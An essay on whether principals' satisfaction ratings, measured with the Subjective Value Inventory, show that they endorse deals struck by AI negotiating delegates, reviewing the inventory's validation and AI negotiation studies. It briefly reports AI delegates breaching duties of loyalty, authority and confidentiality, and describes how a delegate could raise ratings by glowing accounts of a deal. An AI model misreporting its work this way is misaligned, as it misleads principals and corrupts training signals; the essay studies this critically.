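# Subjective value in negotiation as evidence that a principal endorses a deal

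## Deals, feelings about them, and endorsement

Psychologists use the term "subjective value" for the social and emotional consequences of a negotiation, meaning how the participants feel about the terms, themselves, the process and the other side. Researchers measure it with the Subjective Value Inventory (SVI), a 16-item questionnaire developed for people who bargain for themselves. AI systems now bargain on people's behalf, and those people could answer similar questions afterwards. It is an open question whether a high score would show that they endorse the deal.

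A tenant whose lease is about to run out asks an AI system to renew it. The system agrees with the landlord on $1,900 a month for 18 months, with repainting. The tenant says she is pleased with the deal, but she does not know that the landlord would also have accepted $1,850 a month for 12 months without repainting.

Her remark expresses how she feels, but it does not settle what the lease is worth to her or whether she would approve of it after considering the facts, including the landlord's other terms.

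### The parties and the terms

The tenant is the principal, the person someone else negotiates for. The AI system is her delegate, and the landlord is the counterpart. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) draws on the law of agency to test AI negotiators, and lists what a principal hands over: the authority to bind her, private information, and a stake in the outcome. How much control she keeps depends on the arrangement. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a Delegate, which acts autonomously for the person, from an Advisor, whose proposals the person may veto, and a Coach, which comments on the person's own proposals. The tenant used a Delegate in this sense and learned the terms after the system had agreed to them.

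Each side has a reservation value, the worst terms it would accept before walking away. If the tenant would move out rather than pay more than $2,000 a month for the lease she got, then $2,000 is her reservation value for a lease of that length and condition. The $1,850 package does not reveal the landlord's reservation value, since the landlord might have gone lower. Any rent between the two limits leaves both parties better off than no lease, so a delegate has good reason to keep its principal's limit private. Liu measured the effect of disclosing the limit, using a simple rule-based agent and a scripted counterpart. Without disclosure, the agent captured on average 70% of the distance between its principal's limit and the best terms within reach. When Liu added one sentence disclosing the limit, the share fell to zero, because the counterpart offered exactly that limit and held to it.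 Liu made this counterpart harsher than today's language models, which often fail to exploit a limit they know. Still, if the tenant's delegate had disclosed her limit, she might well be paying $2,000, and she could not have learned why from the lease.

The parties' interests conflict on the rent, since every dollar the tenant saves is a dollar the landlord loses. Negotiation researchers call this distributive bargaining. But the two sides may care unequally about the length of the lease and the repainting. An empty flat may cost the landlord so much that 18 months of certainty helps the landlord more than it inconveniences the tenant. The landlord may also be able to get the walls painted for less than the tenant would gladly pay. Each side can then give way on what matters less to it in exchange for what matters more. Researchers call this log-rolling, and they call negotiations that have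 room for it integrative. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, included a landlord–tenant case of this type in a competition that ran to about 120,000 negotiations between AI agents. They scored the value an agent claimed for its own side separately from the value the two agents created between them.

Objective value is what the agreed terms are worth to a party, in money or in points on a scoring scheme. The same lease can have a different objective value for the tenant depending on her priorities. Over the first 12 months she pays $600 more than she would have paid on the landlord's other terms, and in return she gets the repainting and a further six months at a fixed rent. If the repainting is worth $400 to her and the security of the extra six months is worth $300, she comes out $100 ahead. If she instead counts the extra six months as a $500 burden,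 because she may have to move for work next year, she comes out $700 behind.

Experimenters avoid this difficulty by assigning the priorities themselves. In Zhu and colleagues' study, 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three, and each player was given a private valuation for the chips. The researchers could therefore calculate what every trade was worth to each player and compare a group's total with the highest total possible. A tenant's deal can't be scored this way because nobody has assigned the tenant's priorities.

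### Being pleased and approving

Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu (2006) introduced the term subjective value in *What do people value when they negotiate?* and built the SVI, which has questions on the instrumental outcome, the self, the process and the relationship. They were writing about people who had negotiated for themselves, and the tenant did not, so applying the term to her is already an inference from their work. Satisfaction rating is a broader term for any report of how pleased someone is with a deal, whether a simple "I'm pleased", an answer to a single question or the full SVI.

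Curhan and colleagues also explain why negotiators rely on their feelings. Outside a classroom exercise, a person may know the exact dollar value of a deal but will rarely know the best deal the other side would have accepted, or what others would have obtained in the same position. Feelings of success are then often the only feedback available. The tenant, likewise, knows about the $1,900 but cannot know about the $1,850.

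Reflective endorsement, as a working definition, is the principal's approval of a deal after considering it with the relevant facts in view. Philosophers disagree about what such approval requires, and the definition leaves much of that open. For the lease, the relevant facts would include the landlord's other terms, the going rent for similar flats, and the tenant's own plans for the next year and a half. She could endorse the lease without concluding that it was the best available. On hearing about the $1,850, she might not mind, because the walls needed painting and she planned to stay. Or she might feel that her delegate had tied her down for six months just to get her some paint. In either case, she would have said she was pleased before she heard about it.

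A principal can also endorse a deal despite giving it a low rating. A tenant who found her lease renewal tiresome and rated it poorly might look over the alternatives and decide that she would sign again.

Endorsement also differs from authorisation. In Liu's benchmark, a simulated principal gives the delegate a threshold above which it may accept offers on its own and a lower limit it may never cross. If the delegate asks about an offer between the two, the principal approves it. This is a sensible way to check whether a delegate has stayed within its authority, but the principal approves based on the numbers alone, without reflecting on the deal. The tenant may have authorised any rent up to $2,000 and still regret a $1,900 lease after thinking it over.

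### Why anyone would ask about feelings instead

The company that supplies the delegate may want to know whether its customers endorse the deals they get. It could score each deal against the customer's wishes or ask for the customer's considered judgement, but both are hard.

Wishes are often too vague to use for scoring. The tenant might have told her delegate that she wanted to stay, hoped the rent would not jump, and would like the walls painted. The delegate could not tell from this whether she would give up an extra six months for fresh paint. Two experiments by the AI company Anthropic give some idea of how much a short briefing leaves out. In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each, and AI agents then bought and sold their belongings for them. One agent judged its principal's taste well but bought him the same snowboard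 he already owned, because it didn't know he had it. In *Project Swap* (2026), employees traded books through agents after a five-minute chat, and also ranked ten books themselves as a check. The agents' rankings agreed with their principals' on 61% of pairs, where guessing would have given about half. Anthropic called this surprisingly good for so short a conversation, and it is, but the agents still ordered 39% of pairs wrongly. The company concluded that its market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about the participants, and much less because of how they traded.

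A longer briefing would help only partly. *AcCoRD* (2026), a benchmark for how AI agents collaborate with users, includes preferences that a user holds with some flexibility and others that the user forms only when the agent brings up relevant information. Direct questions at the start cannot draw out the second kind, because those preferences do not exist yet. If the tenant had not thought about the length of her lease until the landlord proposed 18 months, she had no earlier preference on that point to score the deal against. People also differ in how well they can brief an agent. *Agentic Interactions* (2026), an experiment in which people wrote instructions for agents that bought and sold for them, reports significant variation in people's ability to make an agent follow their objectives, and warns of a "specification hazard" in delegation. A deal that scores well against poor instructions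 may still be a poor deal for the person who wrote them.

Considered judgement avoids these problems, but it requires information and time. Someone would have to assemble the facts for the tenant, and the landlord has little reason to disclose the most useful one, which is what other terms the landlord would have accepted. Curhan and colleagues remark that it would be implausible, and uncomfortable, for a real negotiation to end with both sides fully disclosing the worst terms they would have accepted. The tenant would then need time to think about the facts. This may be reasonable to ask for one lease, but it becomes less reasonable as deals multiply, and delegation has most to offer when there are many small deals. Vaccaro and colleagues cite Walmart, which has used an automated system since 2022 to renegotiate supplier contracts that human negotiators could not feasibly take one at a time.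 In Project Deal, the agents struck 186 deals in the market that counted, all without going back to their principals for approval (Anthropic adds that it does not think agents should work this way in the real world). If each deal had required an hour of guided reflection, there would have been little point in delegating.

Satisfaction ratings can appeal to developers because a principal can rate any deal in a minute, without a scoring scheme or knowledge of the counterpart's limits. For Project Deal, Anthropic asked, among other questions, whether agents could make deals that people would "be happy with", and surveyed the participants on their satisfaction afterwards.

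### What a stand-in measure has to do

A stand-in measure is something easy to measure that people use in place of what they want to know. Satisfaction could stand in for endorsement if principals who would endorse their deals on reflection gave reliably higher ratings than those who would not. The reliability needed depends on the use. A developer who compares two delegates over thousands of deals can tolerate a lot of error in each rating, as long as the errors do not favour one delegate. The tenant needs a more accurate rating because they want to know about only one lease.

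Liu's results show that a measure can work well for one of these uses and poorly for the other, though Liu studied deal rate rather than satisfaction. Developers often judge negotiating agents by deal rate, the share of negotiations that end in agreement. Liu compared it, across 17 AI models, with a stricter measure that required the correct outcome and no breach of loyalty, authority or confidentiality. The two measures ranked the models similarly, so a developer could have used deal rate to choose between them. But 48% of the agreements breached at least one duty to the principal, with rates for individual models ranging from 18% to 96%. A closed deal was therefore very little evidence that the delegate had acted properly in it. Liu did not collect satisfaction ratings, which might do better or worse.

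Zhu and colleagues found that people's preferences failed even to rank forms of help by how well they worked. More participants preferred the Advisor (44%) than the Delegate (19%), but only access to the Delegate significantly increased groups' total gains. The researchers caution against treating people's adoption of a tool as a proxy for how well it works. The result bears on satisfaction ratings only by analogy, because liking a way of working differs from being satisfied with a deal.

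A good stand-in must also stay the same when the thing it stands for has not changed. Delegation makes this harder, because the tenant may hear about the negotiation only from the delegate that conducted it. The delegate could raise her rating by describing the renewal in glowing terms, without changing her rent. If the developer then trained the delegate on such ratings, the training would reward glowing reports as well as real improvements in the terms.

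In psychology, validity is the degree to which evidence supports a proposed interpretation of a score, so the same questionnaire can be valid for one interpretation and not for another. Good evidence that the SVI measures how negotiators feel would not by itself justify interpreting a high score from the tenant as her endorsement of the lease.

How much more it would take depends on what makes a deal good for the person it binds, and there are three views on this. The first is that feelings are part of what a deal is worth, so the tenant's pleasure counts in the lease's favour, whatever else the landlord would have accepted. The second is that a deal should be scored against the principal's priorities, with her feelings as at most a rough guide to the score. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of AI agents that bargain over supply contracts, takes this approach, since its central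 question is whether the agents advance their principals' economic interests. The third is that endorsement requires an informed and considered judgement, which the tenant can't make until someone tells her about the $1,850.

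## How the Subjective Value Inventory was built and tested

Negotiation research long paid more attention to what people got than to how they felt about it. Curhan and colleagues cite a review of studies from 1993 to 2002, only 16% of which measured negotiators' perceptions or attitudes as an outcome. Researchers also had no agreed way to measure them, so when two studies disagreed, the reason might have been that they used different questionnaires rather than that the negotiators felt differently.

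Curhan and colleagues set out to write one questionnaire covering the whole range of subjective outcomes in negotiation. In a 1990 review, the psychologist Leigh Thompson had divided these outcomes into perceptions of the bargaining situation, of the other party and of oneself, and Curhan and colleagues added feelings about the final terms. They began by asking negotiators what they cared about, rather than assuming that this list captured it. The figures that follow come from their 2005 manuscript, and some details changed before publication in 2006.

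### What negotiators listed and how experts sorted it

The first study had 103 participants: 43 undergraduates, 32 members of the public who answered notices around Boston, and 28 union and management negotiators at a workshop. Each participant recalled one business and one personal negotiation from the past year, listed everything that had mattered in them, and rated the importance of each entry from 1 to 7. The researchers defined negotiation broadly, as any situation in which people have a goal and must communicate with someone else to reach it.

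Participants gave about four entries per negotiation, about 900 in total. Four coders sorted these into 20 categories, from price and quality to trust, saving face and religious duty. The most common concern was the terms of the agreement, with nearly half of all entries, but half of the participants named no objective term. Participants who named both terms and other concerns rated them about equally. Terms averaged 5.38 and other concerns 5.31 for business negotiations, compared with 5.37 and 5.38 for personal ones.

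These ratings are good evidence that people care about more than the terms, but weaker evidence of how much the other things matter to them. Participants listed only what had mattered to them, so high ratings were likely for everything on the list, and nobody had to give up one thing to get another. Some of the most striking averages also come from very few answers. Morality averaged 6.7 in business negotiations, well above the terms, but only about ten entries fell into that category.

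The 20 categories were too many for a short questionnaire, and the researchers did not yet know how the categories were related. For the second study they recruited 15 members of the Program on Negotiation, a research centre at Harvard, including professors, mediation trainers and consultants. Each expert sorted 40 cards, two examples from each category, into piles of similar cards. The researchers measured the distance between two cards as the number of experts who put them in different piles. They then used cluster analysis, which joins the closest items into groups and the closest groups into larger ones.

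The cards fell into four groups, which the researchers named feelings about the instrumental outcome, the self, the process and the relationship. A second method, which plots the cards as points in space, produced the same four groups. The process cards (being listened to, a calm discussion) lay close to the relationship cards (being trusted, no damage to the friendship), and the two groups merged into a larger one that the researchers called rapport.

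The self group was mixed from the start. It held the cards about saving face and self-esteem, but also those about doing the right thing, feeling happy and treating third parties well. It also held the card about liking the outcome, while the instrumental group held mostly concrete gains, such as a refund, a bonus or a price below a limit. The experts had therefore separated getting a good result from being glad about it. The finished questionnaire does not keep this separation, because its instrumental questions ask mainly how satisfied people are with what they got.

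### From trial questions to a score

The researchers next drafted trial questions for each group. They report 66 in total, although their counts for the four groups (14, 8, 19 and 20) add up to 61. The group about the self had the fewest, with 8. Each of 141 business students at Berkeley then recalled a recent negotiation and answered every question about it.

The researchers chose among the questions using factor analysis, which looks for questions whose answers rise and fall together. If people who say the other side listened also tend to say it considered their wishes, a single underlying feeling may explain both answers. Statisticians call this presumed common cause a factor. A question's loading measures how closely its answers follow the factor, with 1 being a perfect match.

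The researchers analysed each group of questions separately and kept four from each. They looked for questions that had high loadings and correlated well with each other but differed in content. The loadings of the questions they kept ranged from .67 to .88 for the instrumental outcome, .71 to .84 for the process and .79 to .85 for the relationship, but only from .61 to .66 for the self.

Respondents answer on a scale from 1 to 7, or circle "NA" if a question doesn't apply. The scale is the same in the manuscript and in the version translated in *Spanish Adaptation of the Subjective Value Inventory* (Lorenzo Lago, Morales Domínguez and Sabucedo Cameselle, 2020), though one question about the self differs. In the manuscript, it is about whether the respondent behaved appropriately, and in the later version, it is about the effect on the respondent's self-image. A classroom copy, Curhan, Elfenbein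 and Xu's *Subjective Value Inventory (SVI)* (2005), uses a scale from 1 to 5 and includes a scoring key. The scorer reverses the two negatively worded questions, averages the four answers for each factor, and then averages the four factors for a global score.

Suppose a neighbour of the tenant renewed his own lease in person with the same landlord. He likes the rent he got but found the landlord curt and evasive. The table shows how he might answer the later version of the questionnaire, with the questions shortened. Reversing an answer on the 1-to-7 scale means subtracting it from 8.

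| Factor | Questions in brief, with his answers | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental outcome | Satisfied with his own outcome (6); satisfied with the balance between the two sides' outcomes (5); felt that he lost (2, reversed to 6); terms fit standards such as fairness or precedent (5) | 5.5 |
| Self | Lost face (3, reversed to 5); felt more competent as a negotiator (4); kept to his principles (7); effect on his self-image (4) | 5.0 |
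| Process | Landlord listened (3); process was fair (4); satisfied with the ease of reaching agreement (3); landlord considered his wishes (4) | 3.5 |
| Relationship | Overall impression of the landlord (3); satisfied with the relationship (3); trusts the landlord (2); good foundation for the future (4) | 3.0 |

His global score is (5.5 + 5.0 + 3.5 + 3.0) ÷ 4 = 4.25, barely above the midpoint, although he is fairly pleased with the lease. A tenant who liked the landlord very much but regretted the rent could also score 4.25. The terms count for a quarter of the global score and rapport for half. The scoring key sets these weights without regard to the neighbour's own priorities. The instrumental score measures how he feels about the lease itself.

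Even that score covers more than his own benefit, since the questions about balance and standards also concern what the landlord got and what is customary. Answering them takes judgement as much as feeling. The published definition of subjective value allows for both. *The Effects of Subjective Value on Future Consequences*, a later book chapter, quotes it as covering "social, perceptual, and emotional consequences". The neighbour could answer every question from experience because he did the bargaining, but the tenant would have trouble with several because she left it to her delegate.

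### How well the four factors hold together

The researchers had analysed each group of questions separately, so they still had to check that four groups were the right number. They used confirmatory factor analysis, which measures how far the answers depart from a grouping of questions specified in advance. They tested three groupings on the Berkeley sample and on a new sample of 272 business students in Los Angeles. Half of the new sample rated a salary role-play they had just finished, and half rated a real negotiation outside class. The way the questions grouped together did not differ between the two halves.

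The table shows how well each pattern fit the new sample. Lower values are better in the first three columns, and values closer to 1 are better in the last column. The bottom row shows the standards for a good fit that Lorenzo Lago and colleagues later applied in Spain.

| Pattern | Chi-square per degree of freedom | RMSEA | SRMR | CFI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One factor | 3.88 | .103 | .070 | .860 |
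| Instrumental, self and rapport | 2.98 | .085 | .072 | .906 |
| The same, with rapport divided into process and relationship | 2.75 | .080 | .054 | .920 |
| Standard for a good fit | below 3 | .06 or less | .08 or less | .95 or more |

RMSEA and SRMR are two measures of the average mismatch between the pattern and the data, and CFI compares the pattern with a baseline in which no questions are related. The pattern with a divided rapport factor fits significantly better than either rival in both samples, but it meets only two of the four standards. The four-part structure is therefore the best of the three and describes the answers reasonably well, though not closely.

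The case for treating process and relationship as parts of one larger factor is strong. Scores on the two correlated at .83, and a standard correction for random error, which lowers correlations, raises this to about .96. The two sets of questions therefore come close to measuring the same thing. This makes sense because nearly all of them concern the counterpart, and a person who felt heard will usually come away with some trust as well. Curhan and colleagues kept the two apart for theoretical reasons, because they associate process with cooler judgements about how the discussion went and relationship with warmer feelings about the person.

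The self factor has a different problem, which shows in its low reliability. Reliability measures how consistently the questions within one scale agree with each other, from 0 to 1, and researchers commonly ask for at least .70. The instrumental scale reached .86, the process scale .85 and the relationship scale .88, but the self scale reached only .63. For a scale with four questions, .63 implies an average correlation of about .30 between questions, compared with about .65 for the relationship scale.

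The figure may be low because the questions cover different things. A negotiator may keep to her principles and come away feeling incompetent, or feel very competent and slightly ashamed of a bluff. The researchers suggest that the self may have several sides. If so, the low figure is partly due to the breadth of the subject and not only to poor questions, but one person's self score is still hard to interpret.

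Lorenzo Lago and colleagues tested the inventory again between 2017 and 2019, on 345 students and professionals in Spain who each described a real negotiation. In 2020 they knew of no other check of its measurement properties since the original. A check was overdue because the inventory's structure was based entirely on data from business students, and the first study had found that groups differ in what they care about. For example, trust made up 16% of the practitioners' entries but 5% of the students'.

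The Spanish answers fitted the four-part pattern better than the American ones had, and met all four standards (CFI was .98 and RMSEA .050). But the self scale did even worse, with a reliability of .57. On average, its questions shared only a quarter of their variance with the factor they were meant to measure. Three of its four questions were also statistically related to questions about the instrumental outcome. Lorenzo Lago and colleagues recommend dropping the self factor and using the remaining 12 questions.

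They had a further reason concerning comparisons between men and women. For such comparisons to be fair, the questions must at least group into the same factors for both sexes. The full 16-question version failed this test, with a CFI of .88 and an RMSEA of .12. The 12-question version did better, at .94 and .09. Lorenzo Lago and colleagues judged this acceptable, though both figures miss the standards they had set for a good fit. They did not test the stricter conditions required for comparing average scores. So if women rated an AI delegate lower than men did, a developer could not be sure from this evidence that the women liked it less.

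Feelings about the process and the relationship were also a much poorer guide to feelings about the terms in the Spanish data than in the original American data. The instrumental score correlated at .70 with the process score and .72 with the relationship score in the American data, compared with .38 and .42 in the Spanish data. The cause is unclear because the samples differed in age, occupation, language and the negotiations they described.

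Other researchers have altered the inventory. *People prefer to negotiate with women, even when outcomes are identical* used 13 of the questions, reworded as statements to agree or disagree with. In one of its studies, respondents read chat transcripts and imagined being one of the two parties, rather than negotiating themselves. Such changes may be sensible, but the reliability and fit of the original 16 questions may not hold for a shorter list, new wording or respondents who only read about the negotiation.

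### Ratings, points and the choice of a teammate

Researchers test what a questionnaire measures by comparing its scores with other information about the same people, because consistent answers alone do not show this. A questionnaire has convergent validity if its scores correlate with measures of related things, divergent validity if they do not correlate with measures of things that should be distinct, and predictive validity if they predict later outcomes.

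Curhan and colleagues tested all three in their fourth study, with 104 master's students on a negotiation course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The students were randomly paired to negotiate a sale of recycling equipment between two fictional firms. On some issues one side's gain was the other's loss, on some both sides wanted the same thing, and on others both could benefit by trading concessions (log-rolling). Every possible agreement was worth a known number of points to each side, so the researchers could compare each student's result with those of others in the same role. Afterwards the students completed the SVI, established questionnaires on trust and fairness, and some single questions, including one about satisfaction with the settlement.

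The table shows how the scores correlated with four of these measures. A correlation of 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

| SVI score | Points earned | Satisfaction with the settlement (one question) | Trust in the counterpart | Willingness to negotiate with them again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental outcome | .25 | .83 | .38 | .55 |
| Self | −.06 | .53 | .16 | .31 |
| Process | .16 | .71 | .64 | .68 |
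| Relationship | .05 | .61 | .57 | .71 |
| Whole SVI | .12 | .81 | .45 | .63 |

In the column for points, only the correlation with the instrumental score (.25) is statistically significant. Students who earned more points tended to feel better about their outcome, but the tendency was weak. Differences in points accounted for about 6% of the variation in instrumental scores, and with a sample of this size the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about .06 to .42. The scores for self, process and relationship had no detectable link with points, and neither did the SVI as a whole.

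Curhan and colleagues count these near-zero figures in the inventory's favour, because if every score had risen with points, the SVI might have measured only general satisfaction at having done well. Their reasoning is sound for a measure of feelings, but the same figures are a reason for caution about using the whole SVI to judge the terms of a deal.

The agreement with other questionnaires was much stronger. Trust correlated mainly with the process and relationship scores, and a sense that the outcome was fairly divided correlated mainly with the instrumental score. The researchers report that all seven of their predictions of this kind held, but their figures support only six. They had expected feeling properly informed to correlate most strongly with the process score, but the correlation was .65 with process and .66 with relationship. The difference is trivial, and it is another sign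 that the two parts of rapport are hard to tell apart.

A single question about satisfaction with the settlement, which is not part of the SVI, correlated at .81 with the whole inventory and .83 with its instrumental part. Some of that agreement will be due to the same people answering both at one sitting. Still, a developer who only wants to know how pleased people are may gain little from asking the SVI's 16 questions instead, though they are more useful for learning what people are pleased about.

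The students had earlier completed questionnaires on five broad personality traits, such as agreeableness and extraversion, and on Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others. None of these traits correlated significantly with any SVI score, and the largest correlation was .20. A sample of about 100 would miss weak correlations, but high ratings clearly did not come only from agreeable people.

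The researchers tested predictive validity at the end of the course, some weeks later. Before a negotiation between teams that counted towards their grades, the students rated three earlier counterparts as possible teammates. The instructor used these ratings to form the teams, so students had a reason to answer carefully.

Students who had reported subjective value one standard deviation above average rated their counterpart .42 standard deviations higher as a teammate, holding constant both sides' points and the counterpart's own subjective value. The same difference in the student's own points predicted a rating .05 standard deviations higher, which is indistinguishable from zero. Together, the four predictors explained 15% of the variation in ratings. Subjective value also predicted students' interest in having the counterpart as a business partner or staying in touch (.55). Students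 who had earned more points were, if anything, slightly less interested.

This is the most impressive result of the four studies because the choice came weeks later and had consequences. But it was a choice about a person rather than a deal, and six of the 16 SVI questions are directly about the counterpart or the relationship. It's not very surprising that people who said they trusted someone in October would rather team up with them in November, or that points earned in an exercise mattered less. The analysis used one overall score for subjective value, so it can't show whether feelings about the terms contributed anything.

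### What the validation supports

Elfenbein, one of the inventory's creators, describes it as a free tool for research and classrooms, and the evidence suits those settings. Researchers can use it to compare how groups of people felt after bargaining under different conditions, and teachers can use it to get students to think about more than their points. There is also support for using it to predict whether people will want to deal with each other again. *The objective value of subjective value* (Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft, 2010) reports a later experiment with the same link between good feelings and wanting to negotiate again with the same counterpart. The support is weaker for individual scores, especially for the self, and the original validation does not support using a global score to estimate how good someone's terms were.

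The researchers compared ratings with points, other reports of feelings, personality and interest in the counterpart, but not with endorsement. They do not report telling students what the other side would have accepted and then asking whether they still approved of their agreement. Ratings correlated highly with the question about satisfaction, but students answered that question without this information too, so the correlation doesn't show whether they would still have approved if they had known.

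Curhan and colleagues say their biggest limitation is that people may not value what they say they value. They reply that checking such reports would require an objective standard for something inherently subjective, and that the reports are useful because they predict later choices. This is a reasonable defence of a measure of feelings. If the neighbour says the landlord left him annoyed, there is little point in asking whether he is right. But the defence does not help someone who takes a rating as a sign of endorsement, because that interpretation can turn out to be wrong, as it might for the tenant once she hears about the $1,850.

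## The view that feelings are part of what a deal is worth

Curhan and Elfenbein think people are right to care how they feel after a negotiation. In their 2005 manuscript, Curhan and colleagues treat good feelings as valuable in themselves, as a negotiator's own estimate of how well he did, and as a predictor of what he will gain later. They deny that such feelings are necessarily "the consolation prize of a poor bargaining agreement". *The Effects of Subjective Value on Future Consequences* argues that feelings can sometimes matter more than the terms.

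Someone who cared only about money could accept the claim that good feelings lead to better deals later. He would then value those feelings, like a good reputation, for the money they bring. The tenant's pleasure is part of what her lease is worth only if feelings are a good in themselves.

### A good in itself

Curhan and colleagues illustrate this claim with O. Henry's story "The Gift of the Magi". A poor young husband and wife each sell their most prized possession to buy the other a present, and each present is useless because its recipient has sold the thing it was meant for. Both have lost on a scoring scheme, but few readers would say the exchange was worth nothing to the couple.

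The researchers also cite experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer more than a token amount, which Curhan and colleagues interpret as giving up money to feel fair. Some of this generosity may be prudence, since a low offer risks a refusal, but prudence does not explain the refusals. A player who turns down $2 out of $10 in a single round gives up $2 rather than accept a split that seems unfair. Such refusals are better evidence than the lists in the researchers' own first study, because refusing costs the player money.

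If feelings are part of what a deal is worth, it should be possible to put a price on them. Suppose the tenant would pay $15 a month to stay on good terms with a landlord she meets on the stairs. Over 18 months, that comes to $270. If the lease itself left her $100 ahead and she gets along with the landlord, she is $370 ahead in total. If the extra six months were a burden and the lease left her $700 behind, good relations reduce her loss to $430.

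A satisfaction rating does not measure how much a principal would pay for that satisfaction. Two tenants might both rate their relationship with the landlord 6 out of 7, but one might pay $270 to keep it that way and the other nothing. So even someone who accepts that feelings are a good in themselves has to find out how much they matter to this principal before weighing them against the rent.

### Being heard

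The SVI's questions about the process overlap with older research on procedural justice, the fairness of the way people reach a decision. In their 1975 book *Procedural Justice*, the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker compared ways of settling disputes in experiments modelled on trials. Participants, whether they won or lost, thought a procedure was fairer when the two sides presented their own evidence than when an official gathered it for them. Thibaut and Walker's explanation was that people want control over how their case is presented because they expect it to lead to a fairer result.

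Allan Lind and Tom Tyler, in their 1988 book *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice*, argued that people also value a hearing for its own sake, because they see it as a sign that others respect them and take them seriously. This explanation suits Curhan and Elfenbein's view better, because it allows two tenants with identical leases to have got deals of different worth if only one of their landlords listened. If people wanted a hearing only for its effect on the result, it would add nothing once the result was known.

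*People prefer to negotiate with women, even when outcomes are identical* reports a preference that the terms did not explain. It appeared even when people did not know the counterpart's gender, so something in how the women negotiated must have caused it. The respondents who read transcripts instead of negotiating were in a position closer to a principal's than most people in this research, though they had no deal to live with afterwards.

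Curhan and colleagues themselves distinguish between feeling fairly treated and being fairly treated. They describe subjective value as separate from inherent goods such as justice and voice, and point out that a negotiator may be pleased with an outcome he admits is unfair in his favour. A person may also feel heard when nobody was listening. Suppose a delegate asked the tenant a dozen thoughtful questions about her wishes and then ignored the answers. She might rate the process more highly, and on the view that feelings are a good in themselves, her pleasure would count for something. But if she values having a say rather than the impression of having one, she has not got what she values, and she would probably take back her rating if she found out.

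Applying this research to delegated deals requires two inferences. The first is from disputes decided by a third party, as in Thibaut and Walker's experiments, to negotiations, where the parties decide for themselves. The second is from people who negotiate for themselves to principals who delegate. A principal who delegates does not put her case to the counterpart, so only the delegate can hear her out. Zhu and colleagues found that more people preferred an Advisor, whose proposals they could veto, than preferred a Delegate. This fits the idea that principals want a say, but the participants may have had other reasons, such as doubts about the system's competence.

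### A negotiator's own estimate

Curhan and colleagues describe subjective value as an intuition about how well one did, mainly to explain behaviour. Negotiators have little feedback apart from their feelings and may find it hard to add up their own gains across several issues, so they act on their impression of the deal. The researchers conclude that subjective value may predict what a person does next better than the terms do.

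Feelings can be part of what a deal is worth even if the impression behind them is wrong. A buyer who wrongly thinks he overpaid will avoid the seller next time, just as one who really overpaid would. Curhan and colleagues found only a weak link between points and feelings about the outcome, and they acknowledge that the two can move in opposite directions, for instance when a negotiator aims high, gets more and feels worse about it.

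The argument may also apply less to delegated deals, because an AI delegate can keep a record of every offer and message, while a person who bargains in person usually has only a memory of the conversation. The record would not reveal the landlord's limit, but it might well show that the landlord had offered $1,850 for 12 months without repainting. If someone showed the tenant this record, she would have a better guide than her feelings.

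### Feelings and the next negotiation

Researchers outside psychology now repeat the claim that subjective perceptions predict future negotiation decisions better than the economic result does. *KODIS* (2025), a collection of dispute dialogues from several cultures, includes an eight-question version of the SVI for this reason. The MIT students' choice of teammates supports the claim. It is harder to show that good feelings lead to better terms.

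In a 2010 experiment with two rounds of negotiation, Curhan and colleagues found that people who reported greater subjective value after the first round did better in the second, both individually and jointly with their counterpart. This held after they controlled for the economic results of the first round, so the good feelings did not just reflect having earned more.

Under the 2006 framework, rapport makes each side more concerned for the other and more willing to share information, which helps both sides find trades. This would explain why the joint results improved too. For example, a landlord who trusts the tenant might admit to worrying more about an empty flat than about the rent. The tenant can then offer a longer lease in return for a lower rent.

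The result is still a correlation, because the researchers compared people who happened to feel better with those who felt worse. A pair who work well together may enjoy the first round and do well in the second for the same reason. Controlling for first-round results removes some of this difference, but one round is a rough measure of negotiating skill. Mislin, Boumgarden and colleagues (2015) provide some support for the emotional explanation in *Accounting for reciprocity in negotiation and social exchange*. They found that a profitable or unprofitable earlier exchange changed people's feelings towards the counterpart, their motives and their opening positions in a later negotiation. They attribute this to people wanting to reciprocate good or bad treatment.

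If scores with a particular person are what matter, good feelings should help less when the next counterpart is someone new. Becker and Curhan (2018), in *The Dark Side of Subjective Value in Sequential Negotiations*, found that good feelings do harm in this situation. In one study, business students played buyers or sellers in four negotiations in a row, each against a different person. In the other, employees of an American transport company bargained with a series of fuel suppliers as part of their jobs. In both studies, the better people felt after one negotiation, the worse they did in the next.

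Becker and Curhan had expected pride after a good experience and anger after a bad one to carry over. They found no support for the prediction about anger in either study. Pride accounted for the link in the field study but only partly in the laboratory. According to MIT Sloan's press release *Why Trump’s pride in his negotiating ability may be backfiring* (2017), pride explained the laboratory effect for men but not for women. Curhan's explanation is that people who credit a success to their own talent lower their guard against the next counterpart.

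Curhan told MIT News in *When negotiating, pride goeth before destruction* that the pattern among the fuel buyers disappeared overnight. This makes a passing emotion a more likely explanation than luck. People who have just got an unusually good deal will tend to get a more ordinary one next time, but that should be just as true after a night's sleep. However, an overnight comparison would be based on fewer pairs of negotiations.

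The same good feeling can therefore predict a better or a worse result, depending on who the next negotiation is with and how soon it happens. Neither finding is strong evidence about whether a principal endorses a deal. A fuel buyer who leaves one meeting proud may do badly in the next, but he still approves of the deal he has just made. The people who did better in a second round might have done so because they trusted their counterpart, whatever they thought of their first agreement.

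Both effects also depend on the same person negotiating again. If the tenant is pleased with her lease and sends her delegate to bargain for a car, her pride will not directly affect the bargaining. It might still lead her to set an overconfident target or brief the delegate carelessly, but nobody in these studies gave instructions to a delegate.

### Work after the agreement

Many deals get most of their value after the parties agree. A landlord who has agreed to paint a flat, for example, can do it well or badly. Curhan and colleagues give this as another reason to care about feelings, because the parties need enough goodwill to carry out the contract.

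*Getting to less* (Hart and Schweitzer, 2020) studied this stage directly in six experiments. Each participant played an employee and dealt with a supposed employer who was following a script. They exchanged messages, though in one experiment they sometimes met face to face. Half of the participants could negotiate their wage, while the employer told the other half what they would get. The script aimed for the same pay in both cases, usually 250 points out of the employer's budget of 500. The participants then did a dull or mildly creative task, and the employer would supposedly earn more if they did more. They earned nothing extra for doing more and could stop whenever they liked.

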